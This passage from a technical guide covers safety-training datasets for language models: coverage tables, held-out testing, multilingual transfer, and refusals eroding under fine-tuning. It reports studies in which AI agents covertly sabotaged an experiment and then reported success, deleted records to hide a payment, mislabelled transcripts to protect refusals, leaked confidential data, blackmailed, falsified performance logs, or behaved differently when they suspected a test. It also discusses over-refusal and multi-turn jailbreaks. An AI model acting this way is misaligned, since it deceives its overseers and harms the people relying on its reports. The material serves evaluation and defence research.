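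The simplest repair is to retry the failed prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues did this up to several times, with increasingly forceful instructions to refuse, which left only 79 prompts without an accepted refusal. They also tried giving each failed prompt a generic refusal taken from another prompt. This takes less work, but the response then contains nothing about the request, and stock refusals tend to cause over-refusal. The researchers don't claim that either repair produces a better model.

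Recovering the lost refusals also makes harmless examples more important. A model trained only on refusals, including those recovered by retrying, refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 2% before training. The same team lost far fewer harmless examples. Of the roughly 12,000 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts it generated, only 63 failed the check on the response. A pipeline can therefore lose a fifth of its refusals and almost none of its harmless examples, which leaves a different balance from the one the team planned.

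Quality filters can cause the same kind of loss on a larger scale. STAR-1 discarded about 94% of its examples at the grading stage, before balancing the categories. Balancing can then protect a rare kind of request only if some examples of it remain.

Sometimes a pipeline keeps an example but loses part of it. Claude Opus 4's pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from a published experiment on AI deception, but not the system prompts that set up the experiment's fictional scenario, which involved a chicken company called Jones Foods. An early version of the model sometimes acted as though it had real instructions to protect Jones Foods, even in reply to "How are you?" Anthropic trained the model on better responses to the same prompts, which largely removed the behaviour.

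A developer can catch most of these losses by recording how many examples of each kind enter and leave every stage. If 300 prompts in one category go in and 60 come out, it is worth reading some of the missing 240.

### A table of situations

The counts are easier to use in a table that describes each example by five attributes:

- the topic, such as self-harm or fraud
- the language
- the format, such as a single message, a long conversation or a spreadsheet
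- who gives the harmful instruction: the user, the system prompt, or a text the model reads, such as an email or web page
- the tools available to the model

The developer labels every example in the final training file, then labels a sample of real or expected conversations in the same way. A language model can do most of the labelling if a person checks a sample of its labels. The developer counts harmful and harmless examples separately.

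A complete table quickly becomes too large to fill. With 12 topics, 8 languages, 5 formats, 4 sources of instruction and 6 sets of tools, there are 11,520 combinations. A dataset of 2,400 examples would leave 79% of the table empty, even if every example covered a different combination. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) recommends that an expert choose the attributes and rule out unrealistic combinations, but this is rarely enough on its own.

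Checking pairs of attributes first makes the task manageable. The same table has only 470 pairs, such as "fraud, in Swahili" or "long conversation, with a payment tool", and every example covers ten of them. The idea comes from software testing, where *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) reports that most failures result from interactions between only a few parameters. A language model might fail in more complicated ways, but pairs are a sensible place to start.

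*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, a review by Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), cites an earlier study that found a gap of this kind. Recent commercial models largely resisted single-message jailbreaks translated into languages with little training data, but jailbreaks spread over several messages in the same languages still got harmful answers roughly 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. A developer who counted languages and formats separately could easily miss that combination.

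*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives a measure that suits this comparison. If $U_2$ is the set of pairs that occur in use and $D_2$ is the set that occurs in the training data, the uncovered share is

$$\frac{|U_2 \setminus D_2|}{|U_2|}.$$

It is 0 when the training data includes every pair that occurs in use, and 1 when it includes none of them.

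In this invented example, a pharmacy chain's assistant answers questions, orders medicines and looks up customer records in English and Polish. The team has 1,000 harmful requests with good responses, plus harmless look-alikes that it counts separately. The last column shows how the harmful requests in a pilot were distributed.

| Topic | Language | Format | Instruction from | Tool | Training examples | Share in pilot |
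|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdose | English | Single message | User | None | 610 | 18% |
| Overdose | English | Long conversation | User | None | 90 | 9% |
| Overdose | Polish | Single message | User | None | 100 | 4% |
| Overdose | Polish | Long conversation | User | None | 0 | 5% |
| Drugs without a prescription | English | Single message | User | None | 200 | 15% |
| Drugs without a prescription | English | Single message | User | Ordering | 0 | 30% |
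| Drugs without a prescription | Polish | Long conversation | User | Ordering | 0 | 6% |
| Another person's records | English | Single message | User | Record lookup | 0 | 12% |
| Another person's records | English | Single message | Incoming email | Record lookup | 0 | 1% |

The training data has no examples for situations that make up 54% of the harmful requests in the pilot. It is missing 20 of the pilot's 42 different pairs (48%). Most of the missing pairs involve a tool. The team had written plenty of refusals to tell people how to get drugs without a prescription, but none for cases where the model could have ordered the drugs itself.

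The team could cover all 20 missing pairs by adding examples to the four empty rows that involve tools. But the row for long Polish conversations about overdoses would still be empty. The measure would count every pair in that row as covered, because the Polish examples about ordering drugs would also be long conversations. Since a mistake in a conversation about an overdose could kill someone, the team should write examples for that row too.

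Frequency is also a poor guide to the row about incoming emails. Only 1% of the harmful requests in the pilot came that way, but someone who wanted to steal records could send as many such emails as they liked. Harmful system prompts may also be rare in ordinary use, but people with bad intentions can write them whenever they want. The empty rows are better ranked by how often the situation comes up, how much harm one failure could do, and how easily an attacker could cause it.

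The team doesn't need 610 examples in every row. It could copy some of the English examples and add the product's tool definitions and a realistic system prompt, as Kutasov and colleagues did. New examples are most useful where the right action changes with the setting. With an ordering tool, for instance, the correct response may be to ask for a prescription number and check it before doing anything else.

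### What the counts don't show

A full row in a coverage table can contain bad examples. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports on a small model trained partly on public tool-use data that contained stock refusals. The faulty examples would have looked like excellent coverage of tools in such a table. The model scored perfectly on every measure taken from its own kind of task, but its accuracy on BFCL, an outside test of tool use, was 31.4%, compared with 88.0% without those refusals in the data.

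Language counts are especially easy to misread. Onuoha and colleagues audited 20 datasets for their coverage of Hausa, Swahili and French. They warn that a dataset advertised as having 20,000 examples in 14 languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them, checked by one person. In one project, the Hausa translations fell below the project's own quality threshold, although Swahili translations from the same process passed easily. They also found no Hausa or Swahili examples written by native speakers about self-harm or sexual content. A table should therefore record whether each example is original or translated, and whether a speaker of the language has checked it.

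The model may do well in a situation whose row is empty, since behaviour sometimes carries over from other situations, and it may still fail in one whose row is full. If writing examples for a row takes a lot of work, a developer can first test the model on about 50 prompts of that kind and write training data only if it does badly.

The hardest gaps to find are those that depend on an attribute nobody thought to record. The assistant's name is not one of the five attributes above, yet it changed how often Claude Sonnet 4 committed sabotage. A partial remedy is to have people outside the team, or an automated auditor like Anthropic's, look for failures without seeing the table. When they find a failure that depends on an unrecorded attribute, the developer can add a column for it and count again.

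## Testing on situations unlike the training data

A developer who finds an empty row in the coverage table will usually write examples for it, train again and rerun the test that exposed the problem. If the score improves, the model may have learned to behave well in general or only in situations that look like the test. To find out which, the developer has to test the model in situations that don't resemble the training data.

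### How training on test-like data hides a failure

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on imitation honeypots improved scores on the real ones but not on separate audits. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were trained on such imitations. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on honeypots and still misbehave in other situations. The comparison can't show that the imitation honeypots were to blame, because the other models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways.

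Such training makes a failure quieter because it changes what a pass means. Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability $q$ that the model has some general fault, such as a willingness to harm people to reach its goals. If a faulty model passes the test with probability $a$ and a sound one with probability $b$, then after a pass

$$\Pr(\text{fault} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}.$$

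Suppose a model has a 30% chance of having a fault, and a model without the fault passes the test 95% of the time. If a faulty model passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of a fault from 30% to about 4%. If training on similar scenarios raises a faulty model's chance of passing to 90%, a pass lowers that probability only to about 29%. The training improves the score but makes it much less useful for detecting the fault.

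Kutasov and colleagues still think it is sensible to train directly on some narrow problems, such as susceptibility to one specific jailbreak, where the tested situation is the whole problem. The blackmail test covers only a sample of a much larger set of situations, so a developer should keep tests of that kind out of the training data. Choosing among many candidate datasets by their score on one test also makes the test less reliable, though more slowly than training on it does, so at least one test should play no part in any decision until the end.

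### Leaving one group out

A held-out test covers only situations that somebody has thought of. Leave-one-group-out testing gives a rough idea of how the model would handle a kind of situation that its data omits altogether:

1. Divide the safety data into groups by one attribute, such as topic, language or format.
2. Write test prompts for every group, both harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, from sources that the training data doesn't use.
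3. Remove one group from the training data, including every translation and paraphrase of its examples. Replace it with the same number of examples from the other groups, so that the amount of training stays the same.
4. Train a fresh copy of the starting model on this data and measure its unsafe rate on each group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other group.

If there are $K$ groups and $u_k$ is the unsafe rate on group $k$ after training without group $g$, the gap is

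$$\text{gap}_g = u_g - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq g} u_k.$$

In this invented example, a safety dataset covers four topics, and the test has 200 harmful requests on each.

| Topic removed | Unsafe rate, topics kept | Unsafe rate, topic removed | Gap | Rate on that topic after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 5% |
| Weapons | 6% | 4% | −2 points | 3% |
| Self-harm | 5% | 9% | 4 points | 6% |
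| Stalking | 5% | 19% | 14 points | 7% |

The gap for stalking is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 20 points, while the gap for fraud could easily be due to chance. Even when the data includes stalking examples (last column), the model gives harmful answers to 7% of stalking requests, so about 2 of the 14 points come from the prompts being harder and the other 12 from the missing examples.

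The unsafe rate before any safety training is also useful. If it was 45% on stalking, training on only the other three topics lowered it to 19%, which is about two-thirds of the improvement from the full dataset.

The developer will release the model trained on all four topics, so the 14-point gap won't appear in the product. But a similar gap may appear on neighbouring topics that the dataset doesn't contain, such as secretly monitoring an employee. It could be larger than 14 points, because the team had at least thought of stalking. The harmless look-alikes matter here too, because a model that refuses everything unfamiliar would have a low unsafe rate on any topic removed from training.

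Each group requires another training run, so the test takes less compute with a small dataset. Fine-tuning on the 2,400 examples of Less is Safer took about one GPU-hour, so a test with ten groups would take about ten GPU-hours.

### Transfer to new languages

The largest recent experiment of this kind left some languages out of the training data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) used SFT and then preference tuning to train models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, and tested them in 60. To generate the requests, they replaced the harmful words in English prompts with labelled slots, translated the templates and filled the slots in each language. The training data contained nothing derived from a test prompt. The table gives average unsafe rates before and after training, excluding English.

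| Model | 43 languages in the training data | 16 languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

After training, the gap between the trained and left-out languages was at most 1.2 points, so most of the improvement carried over. For Olmo, the gap slightly overstates how well it carried over, because Olmo was already much safer in the left-out languages before training. Its unsafe rate fell by 88% in the trained languages and 78% in the others. Olmo also refused more harmless requests outside English (19.8%, up from 2.7%), which could account for some of its gain. Over-refusal doesn't explain the results for Apertus, where it fell, or for Llama, where it barely changed.

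The dataset was large, with about 409,000 safety-related examples mixed with 1.85 million general ones, although the templates came from only 2,000 English requests. The result shows that refusals can transfer between languages, but it doesn't show that a few thousand examples would be enough.

Some of the left-out languages also had close relatives in the training data. Apertus gave harmful answers to 0.9% of requests in Bosnian, but it had trained on Croatian and Serbian. In Hausa, which has no close relative in the training data, the rate was 6.9%. Leaving out a whole family of languages at once would better test how a model handles a truly unfamiliar language.

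The averages hide a rise in Olmo's unsafe rate in Amharic from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was in the training data. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* suggests a possible reason. In that 2026 paper, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B without any Swahili data. Before fine-tuning, 87% of its Swahili answers were invalid. Afterwards fewer were invalid, but the unsafe rate rose by a corresponding amount, because the model had become better at writing Swahili without becoming safer in it. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, became safer in the languages missing from its data. Nobody has shown that Olmo's unsafe rate in Amharic rose for the same reason as Qwen3's in Swahili, but a test should count incoherent answers separately so that they aren't mistaken for safe ones.

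Including some data from less common languages seems to help. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared its training method with a version that used data only from high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text). Both models did worse on two tests when trained with the restricted version, though one still gave harmful answers to only 1.16% of requests on one test.

Inspecting a model's internal state cannot yet replace testing it in each language. Researchers can find a direction in that state that accompanies refusal, and adding it can make a model refuse. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that directions taken from languages where the model was already fairly safe also worked in other languages, but those taken from its least safe languages did not work reliably in any language. The similarity between two languages' directions was a poor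 predictor of whether one would work in the other language.

English results are also a poor guide to how a model behaves in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). Results also depend on the exact wording of a request. Testing each template with only one set of slot fillers would have missed roughly half of the templates that sometimes produced a harmful answer.

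### Longer conversations, tools and other kinds of harm

There is less evidence on conversation length. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* how AI agents trained small open models to reduce ten failures, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The researchers then had an auditor model question each trained model in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure at all three lengths. But five turns is short, and the researchers expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days.

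Like GPT-5.2, smaller models sometimes refuse in writing and use a tool anyway. Nawal and colleagues tested seven models and found that 33.6% of the calls to fetch a web page for a harmful request came with a written refusal in the same turn. Counting only the calls can also mislead. The Mistral model fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from information learned in training.

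A tool test should use the same system prompt as the product. In the matched requests that Gupta and colleagues wrote, Gemma made unsafe tool calls on 25% of the requests it refused in chat when it had a neutral system prompt, and on 3% when the prompt included explicit safety rules. For Mistral, the share fell only from 25% to 23%. They also found that the internal signal that accompanies refusal was weaker in four of five models when tools were present. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. Refusal training had the same drawback in two of the models that Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned, so a tool test should also include harmless tasks.

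Transfer is least predictable when the kind of harm changes. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that write harmful code during their own RL training. The user asks for help with an ordinary programming problem, but the system prompt mentions, for instance, that a file records the model's performance and that developers may abandon a model that does badly. Some models add code that falsifies the record. Given only this kind of background information, Llama 3.1 8B wrote harmful code in 74.4% of training runs.

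The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful questions with refusals and 100 harmless questions with helpful answers. This clearly reduced harmful coding in two Qwen3 models but hardly affected Llama. Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmful answers, which should have made it worse, slightly lowered its rate of harmful coding.

Zhang and colleagues' scoring method could have hidden some improvement in Llama. They counted a run as harmful if harmful code appeared even once, and before the refusal training this happened in around 86% of Llama's runs across all the scenarios. After the training, Llama could have written such code much less often within each run and still received nearly the same score. Even so, its refusals of harmful questions were not a good reason to expect safe behaviour in the coding task.

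### Searching for failures nobody has listed

Leave-one-group-out tests can only remove groups that somebody has named. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for other kinds of failure. Blackmail had by then become much rarer in the original tests, at least in Claude models. The researchers wrote simulations of workplaces where an AI agent's mistakes could do serious harm. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, had one model play the people and computer systems while the model under test did the work. The researchers read the transcripts by hand, revised the scenarios and searched again.

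They describe four failures:

- Covert sabotage. An agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file so that the procedure had no effect, then reported a successful run.
- Help with fraud. A founder who is closing a company asks an agent to hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 deleted the payment from the company's records, although it later refused to falsify the board minutes.
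- Deliberate mislabelling. A model has to say whether another model followed its instructions. Several Claude models gave the wrong label when the right one would have been used to train away a refusal they approved of.
- Coaching a whistleblower. An agent believes that its company has published a misleading safety result. After the company blocked its own attempt to contact outsiders, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her to word a question, which she posted in a channel shared with researchers at other companies.

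For three of the scenarios, the researchers fixed the design, ran it 20 times on each model and had GPT-5.5 classify the transcripts. For mislabelling, each model made 90 judgements under each version of the instructions.

| Measure | Selected results |
|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 of 20, Kimi K2.6 1 of 20, ten other models 0 of 200 in total |
| Tampering with company records | DeepSeek V4 20 of 20, GPT-5.5 13 of 20, Claude Opus 4.8 1 of 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0 of 20 |
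| Wrong label, when the right one would train away refusals | Claude Mythos Preview 85.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%, GPT-5.5 11.1% |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | Claude Opus 4.7 3 of 20, six models 1 of 20 each, six models 0 of 20 |

The last row covers only leaks by the model itself, because the researchers had no reliable way to grade coaching automatically.

Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing details until something interesting happened. A model with a low rate may be safer, or the search may have missed the version that would have affected it. The mislabelling test has a similar bias, because every transcript showed a Claude model refusing on grounds that Claude models tend to care about. The rates are also imprecise with only 20 runs.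 Gemini's 11 of 20, for example, has a 95% interval of 34% to 74%.

Comparing a model's results under different instructions avoids the problem of ranking models. When the researchers reversed the instructions, so that the wrong label would train refusals away, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and correct labels were the same, so the stated consequence of the labels must have caused most of the errors. A stricter definition of following instructions cut Mythos Preview's error rate from 85.6% to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give any label, which the researchers consider acceptable.

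Opus 4.8's results also show that one kind of good behaviour can be a poor guide to another. It never sabotaged the experiment covertly and tampered with the records only once, but it mislabelled three-quarters of the transcripts. A test for selfish motives such as avoiding shutdown would probably have missed the mislabelling, because the model was defending behaviour it considered right. Better ethical training could even strengthen that motive unless the training also covers how to object openly.

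A small team can use the same method on a smaller scale. Someone who did not write the training data imagines uses of the product where a mistake would have serious consequences, has an auditor model improvise around each one, and reads the transcripts. When a failure turns up, the team should write several scenarios with the same underlying conflict and keep some of them out of training. If the team trains on all of them, the model will again pass the test because it has seen the situations.

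### When a model recognises the test

Some models notice that they are in a simulation, and they may behave differently as a result. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 5, and no model from another developer did so in more than 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not obviously behave better when it suspected a test. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced suspicion and in 4 of the other 8, but the difference means little with so few runs. The model might have treated the scenario as a story in which sabotage was harmless.

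Recognizing a test can also lower a model's failure rate, even if the model doesn't mention the test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the two released models that had trained on imitation honeypots. When researchers suppressed the parts of its internal state that represent being in a test, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. The suppression could have had other effects, so 7% isn't necessarily the rate in a real deployment, but 0% was probably too low.

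A developer can record how often the model says it suspects a test, and report failure rates with and without those runs. Dropping the runs entirely would also bias the results, because the scenarios that arouse suspicion may also be the most tempting. It helps to build tests from the product's real system prompt, tools and records, and to compare how often the model voices suspicion before and after safety training. If training on ethical dilemmas doubles that rate, a better honeypot score deserves less trust. In some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues reject any training method that makes the model more aware of being tested.

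### What success on measured failures predicts

The study by Chen and colleagues offers the best evidence on how far improvement on one set of tests extends to others. Its automated researchers were agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, and five at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small open model and saw its scores, but never the test questions. Each failure had three to five tests on which the agents tried to raise the model's scores, and another test that they didn't know about.

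On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. If $b_i$ is the untrained model's result on test $i$, $s_i$ is the trained model's result and 1 is perfect, then

$$c_i = \frac{s_i - b_i}{1 - b_i}, \qquad G = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_n)^{1/n}.$$

The agents tried to maximise $G$, the geometric mean. A method that achieved 80%, 80% and 1% of the possible improvement on three tests would have an ordinary average of 54% but a $G$ of only 19%. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting another.

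For all ten failures, the method with the highest $G$ also improved results on the hidden test. But when the researchers let a team optimise for only one test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), the winning method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that test and only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

In a larger repeat of this experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for a different test. All improved their scores on it, but the average change on the tests they had not seen was close to zero. On two of the three tests, the methods that improved the score most also made the model refuse too many harmless requests, so the researchers had to reject them. A developer who tunes a safety dataset against a single benchmark should expect similar results.

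Even with several tests, higher test scores stop predicting better behaviour at some point. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places in the ranking for two failures, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. On deception, they scored 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7, so the top-ranked method was no better than the mid-ranked one. Because they audited only four methods per failure, the researchers treat the levelling-off as an open question.

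In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset had about 2,400 examples and raised the model's audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among its attempts, whereas the main experiments on small models used the audit only at the end. The early version had also already trained on some alignment data, so the 65% score doesn't come from those 2,400 examples alone.

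All these results concern known failures. The hidden tests measured the same ten problems in other ways, and a few were just unused parts of tests the agents were already optimising for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark. Letting the agents work on nine of the failures and then auditing the tenth would come closer to testing for unknown failures. The tenth could improve or get worse, since the researchers note that fixing one failure can worsen another.

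## Checking whether the behaviour survives further training

All the tests so far examine a model at the end of its safety training. Most models then undergo more training, either in the developer's own later stages or by customers who adapt them to a task. If a dataset teaches a safe behaviour in only a few weight updates, further training may undo it just as quickly. If so, a model could pass every test before release and become unsafe soon afterwards, without anyone training it on a harmful example.

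### How ordinary training weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues brought this problem to wide attention in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They found that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples could remove most of a chat model's refusals, and that ordinary data could weaken them too. One pass through the Alpaca instructions raised the share of harmful requests that got a maximally harmful answer from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2 7B Chat.

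Later work shows that the damage depends heavily on how the further training is done. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took two chat models and gave some copies extra safety training, with either 256 examples or about 10,000. They then fine-tuned every copy on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, updating all the weights in some runs and training only an adapter in others. The table gives unsafe rates on 11 categories of harmful request.

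| Model, extra safety examples | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000, all weights | 100, adapter | 5,000, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
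| Qwen2.5 7B, 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The results from training all the weights probably overstate the danger to a real product. Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after training on 100 examples. After 5,000 it fell to 28%, close to the 25% that guessing gives, and nobody would release that model. Training adapters instead left the score at 65% or more, so the adapter columns better represent what a careful customer would do.

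Training on 256 examples brought the unsafe rate to zero, but after further training the model was less safe than the copy that had never seen those examples in seven of eight comparisons. The copies trained on 10,000 examples ended up safer than the 256-example copies, also in seven of eight comparisons. The larger set also gave the model about 39 times as many weight updates, so its advantage may come from longer training rather than more varied data.

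Guo and colleagues think that later training leaves the model's recognition of harm intact and disrupts only the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. The small number of safety examples needed to repair the damage supports this. Ten brought the unsafe rate back to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. To test whether a few unusual examples cause the damage, they also trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training, and unsafe rates were still above 50%.

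### Refusals that all sound alike

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) blame the wording of the safety responses. They gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and counted how often each five-word opening appeared in the answers. The most common opening began about 1% of the answers to harmless instructions but over 20% of the answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

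They then trained a model to answer harmful instructions in one of three ways: a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a response written for each instruction. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and also gave them in response to new harmful instructions. It seems to have learned the refusal as it would learn any fixed string.

The third group's curve shows low word overlap with the expected responses, but this doesn't show that the model learned to be safe more slowly. A model can't predict the exact wording of a response written for an instruction it has never seen.

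A second measurement avoids this problem. Before any of this training, the researchers paired each kind of response with the same four harmful instructions and calculated how much training on it would change the weights in the model's output layer.

| Response | Loss | Size of gradient | Similarity of direction to fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed string | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
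| Fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Response written for the instruction | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

The model already assigned fairly high probability to the tailored responses, so learning them required only a small push. The fixed refusal required a push eight times as large, almost the same size as the one for the unrelated string. Zhang and colleagues call such a refusal an outlier, meaning a narrow response that is far from the model's usual way of writing, easy to fit and easy to overwrite. The measurement used only four instructions, and the responses also differed in length, so it is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it.

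Their remedy, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), has a chat model analyse why each request is harmful, then write a response based on that analysis. Because chat models often give stock refusals, the researchers first weakened that tendency in the copies of Llama and Qwen that wrote the data. For Llama, this cut the share of responses with a stock opening from 94% to 0.2% and raised the average length from 36 words to 117.

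To test the remedy, they trained three base models on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the responses to the harmful ones. They then trained each model on another 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after that second stage.

| Safety responses | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 49.3% → 74.8% | 23.9% → 86.5% | 41.9% → 79.8% |
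| Chat model's usual responses | 46.5% → 63.8% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 37.7% → 68.7% |
| NEST | 28.8% → 58.7% | 10.5% → 70.1% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST gave the safest model before and after the second stage in all three columns, though none of the models is safe after it. Part of NEST's final lead existed before that stage. On Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 points with NEST, against 26 with fixed refusals. The share of safe answers that survived is a fairer measure. With NEST, 58%, 33% and 61% survived on the three models, compared with 50%, 18% and 35% with fixed refusals and 68%, 33% and 50% with the chat model's usual responses. Avoiding fixed refusals therefore clearly helps, but the added analysis has a less certain effect on durability.

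NEST's advantage over fixed refusals also appeared when the later training used a different task, 7,473 school mathematics problems. After that training, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% for the Llama model with fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% for the NEST model. NEST didn't noticeably increase over-refusal. However, before the later training, it gave specific, usable harmful detail on 5.2% of requests, compared with 4.0% for fixed refusals. Zhang and colleagues warn that explaining a danger can itself reveal something.

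A developer can estimate how natural a response is before training on it. Perplexity measures how surprising a response $y$ to a request $x$ is to the starting model:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The researchers measured it on the trained models' answers. Within each model, higher perplexity went with a larger later rise in harm (correlations of 0.49 to 0.67), but across all models the correlation was only 0.28. Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing drafts of a dataset for one model, and Xie and colleagues' method of having the model restate its safety data in its own words should lower it.

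Zhang and colleagues also tested preference tuning and found that a model can score almost perfectly on safety and still fail this way. A Mistral model trained on standard preference pairs gave harmful answers to 0.06% of requests. After further training on 10,000 ordinary instructions, it gave harmful answers to 75.4%. With NEST pairs, the rate rose from 0.2% to 71.3%.

### Larger and less similar safety sets

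Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether safety data wears off faster when it resembles the later task. They represented each example $z$ by the model's internal state $f(z)$ at its last token and compared examples by the cosine similarity

$$\frac{f(z)\cdot f(z')}{\lVert f(z)\rVert\,\lVert f(z')\rVert}.$$

Researchers drew sets of 1,000 and 5,000 examples from a pool of 7,774 safety examples, choosing those most similar to a later task, those least similar, or a random selection. They mixed each set with 52,000 chat examples to train Llama 2 base models, then fine-tuned the resulting models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 conversations with summaries.

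In all eight comparisons with these two tasks, the models trained on the least similar safety data ended up safer than those trained on the most similar. The largest gap was 10.3 percentage points, but the gaps on the 7-billion-parameter model were only 3 to 7 points, and chance could explain any one of them. Random sets did not always fall between the two, since after Alpaca training the random set of 1,000 did worse than the most similar set on both models.

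Size mattered more. Hsiung and colleagues also trained a control model on the chat data without any safety examples, so it is possible to calculate how much of the original safety gain survived. If $u$ is the unsafe rate of the safety-trained model and $c$ that of the control, the retained share is

$$R = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - u_{\text{after}}}{c_{\text{before}} - u_{\text{before}}}.$$

A value of 100% means the safety data makes as much difference after the later training as before, and 0% means it no longer makes any. Applying the formula to their results for random sets and for the full pool gives these values.

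| Model and later task | 1,000 safety examples | 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | −2% | 25% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 17% | 34% | 43% |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | −23% | −6% | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 12% | 15% | 51% |

In every row, the larger set retained more benefit. After Alpaca training, the 1,000 random examples had no remaining benefit, and the 13B models trained on 1,000 or 5,000 random examples were slightly less safe than the control. This is some of the best evidence in favour of scale, because the examples all come from one pool. As with Guo and colleagues' sets, though, the larger sets also meant more weight updates. The experiment doesn't include a small set repeated for as many updates as the large one, so it can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of more updates.

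It is still sensible to write safety data about the situations a product will face. The similarity result is some evidence against this practice, but it isn't strong enough to justify abandoning it. A developer who expects customers to train on medical conversations still needs safety examples about medicine, but can add others that are very different from them.

### Harmless data that moves the boundary

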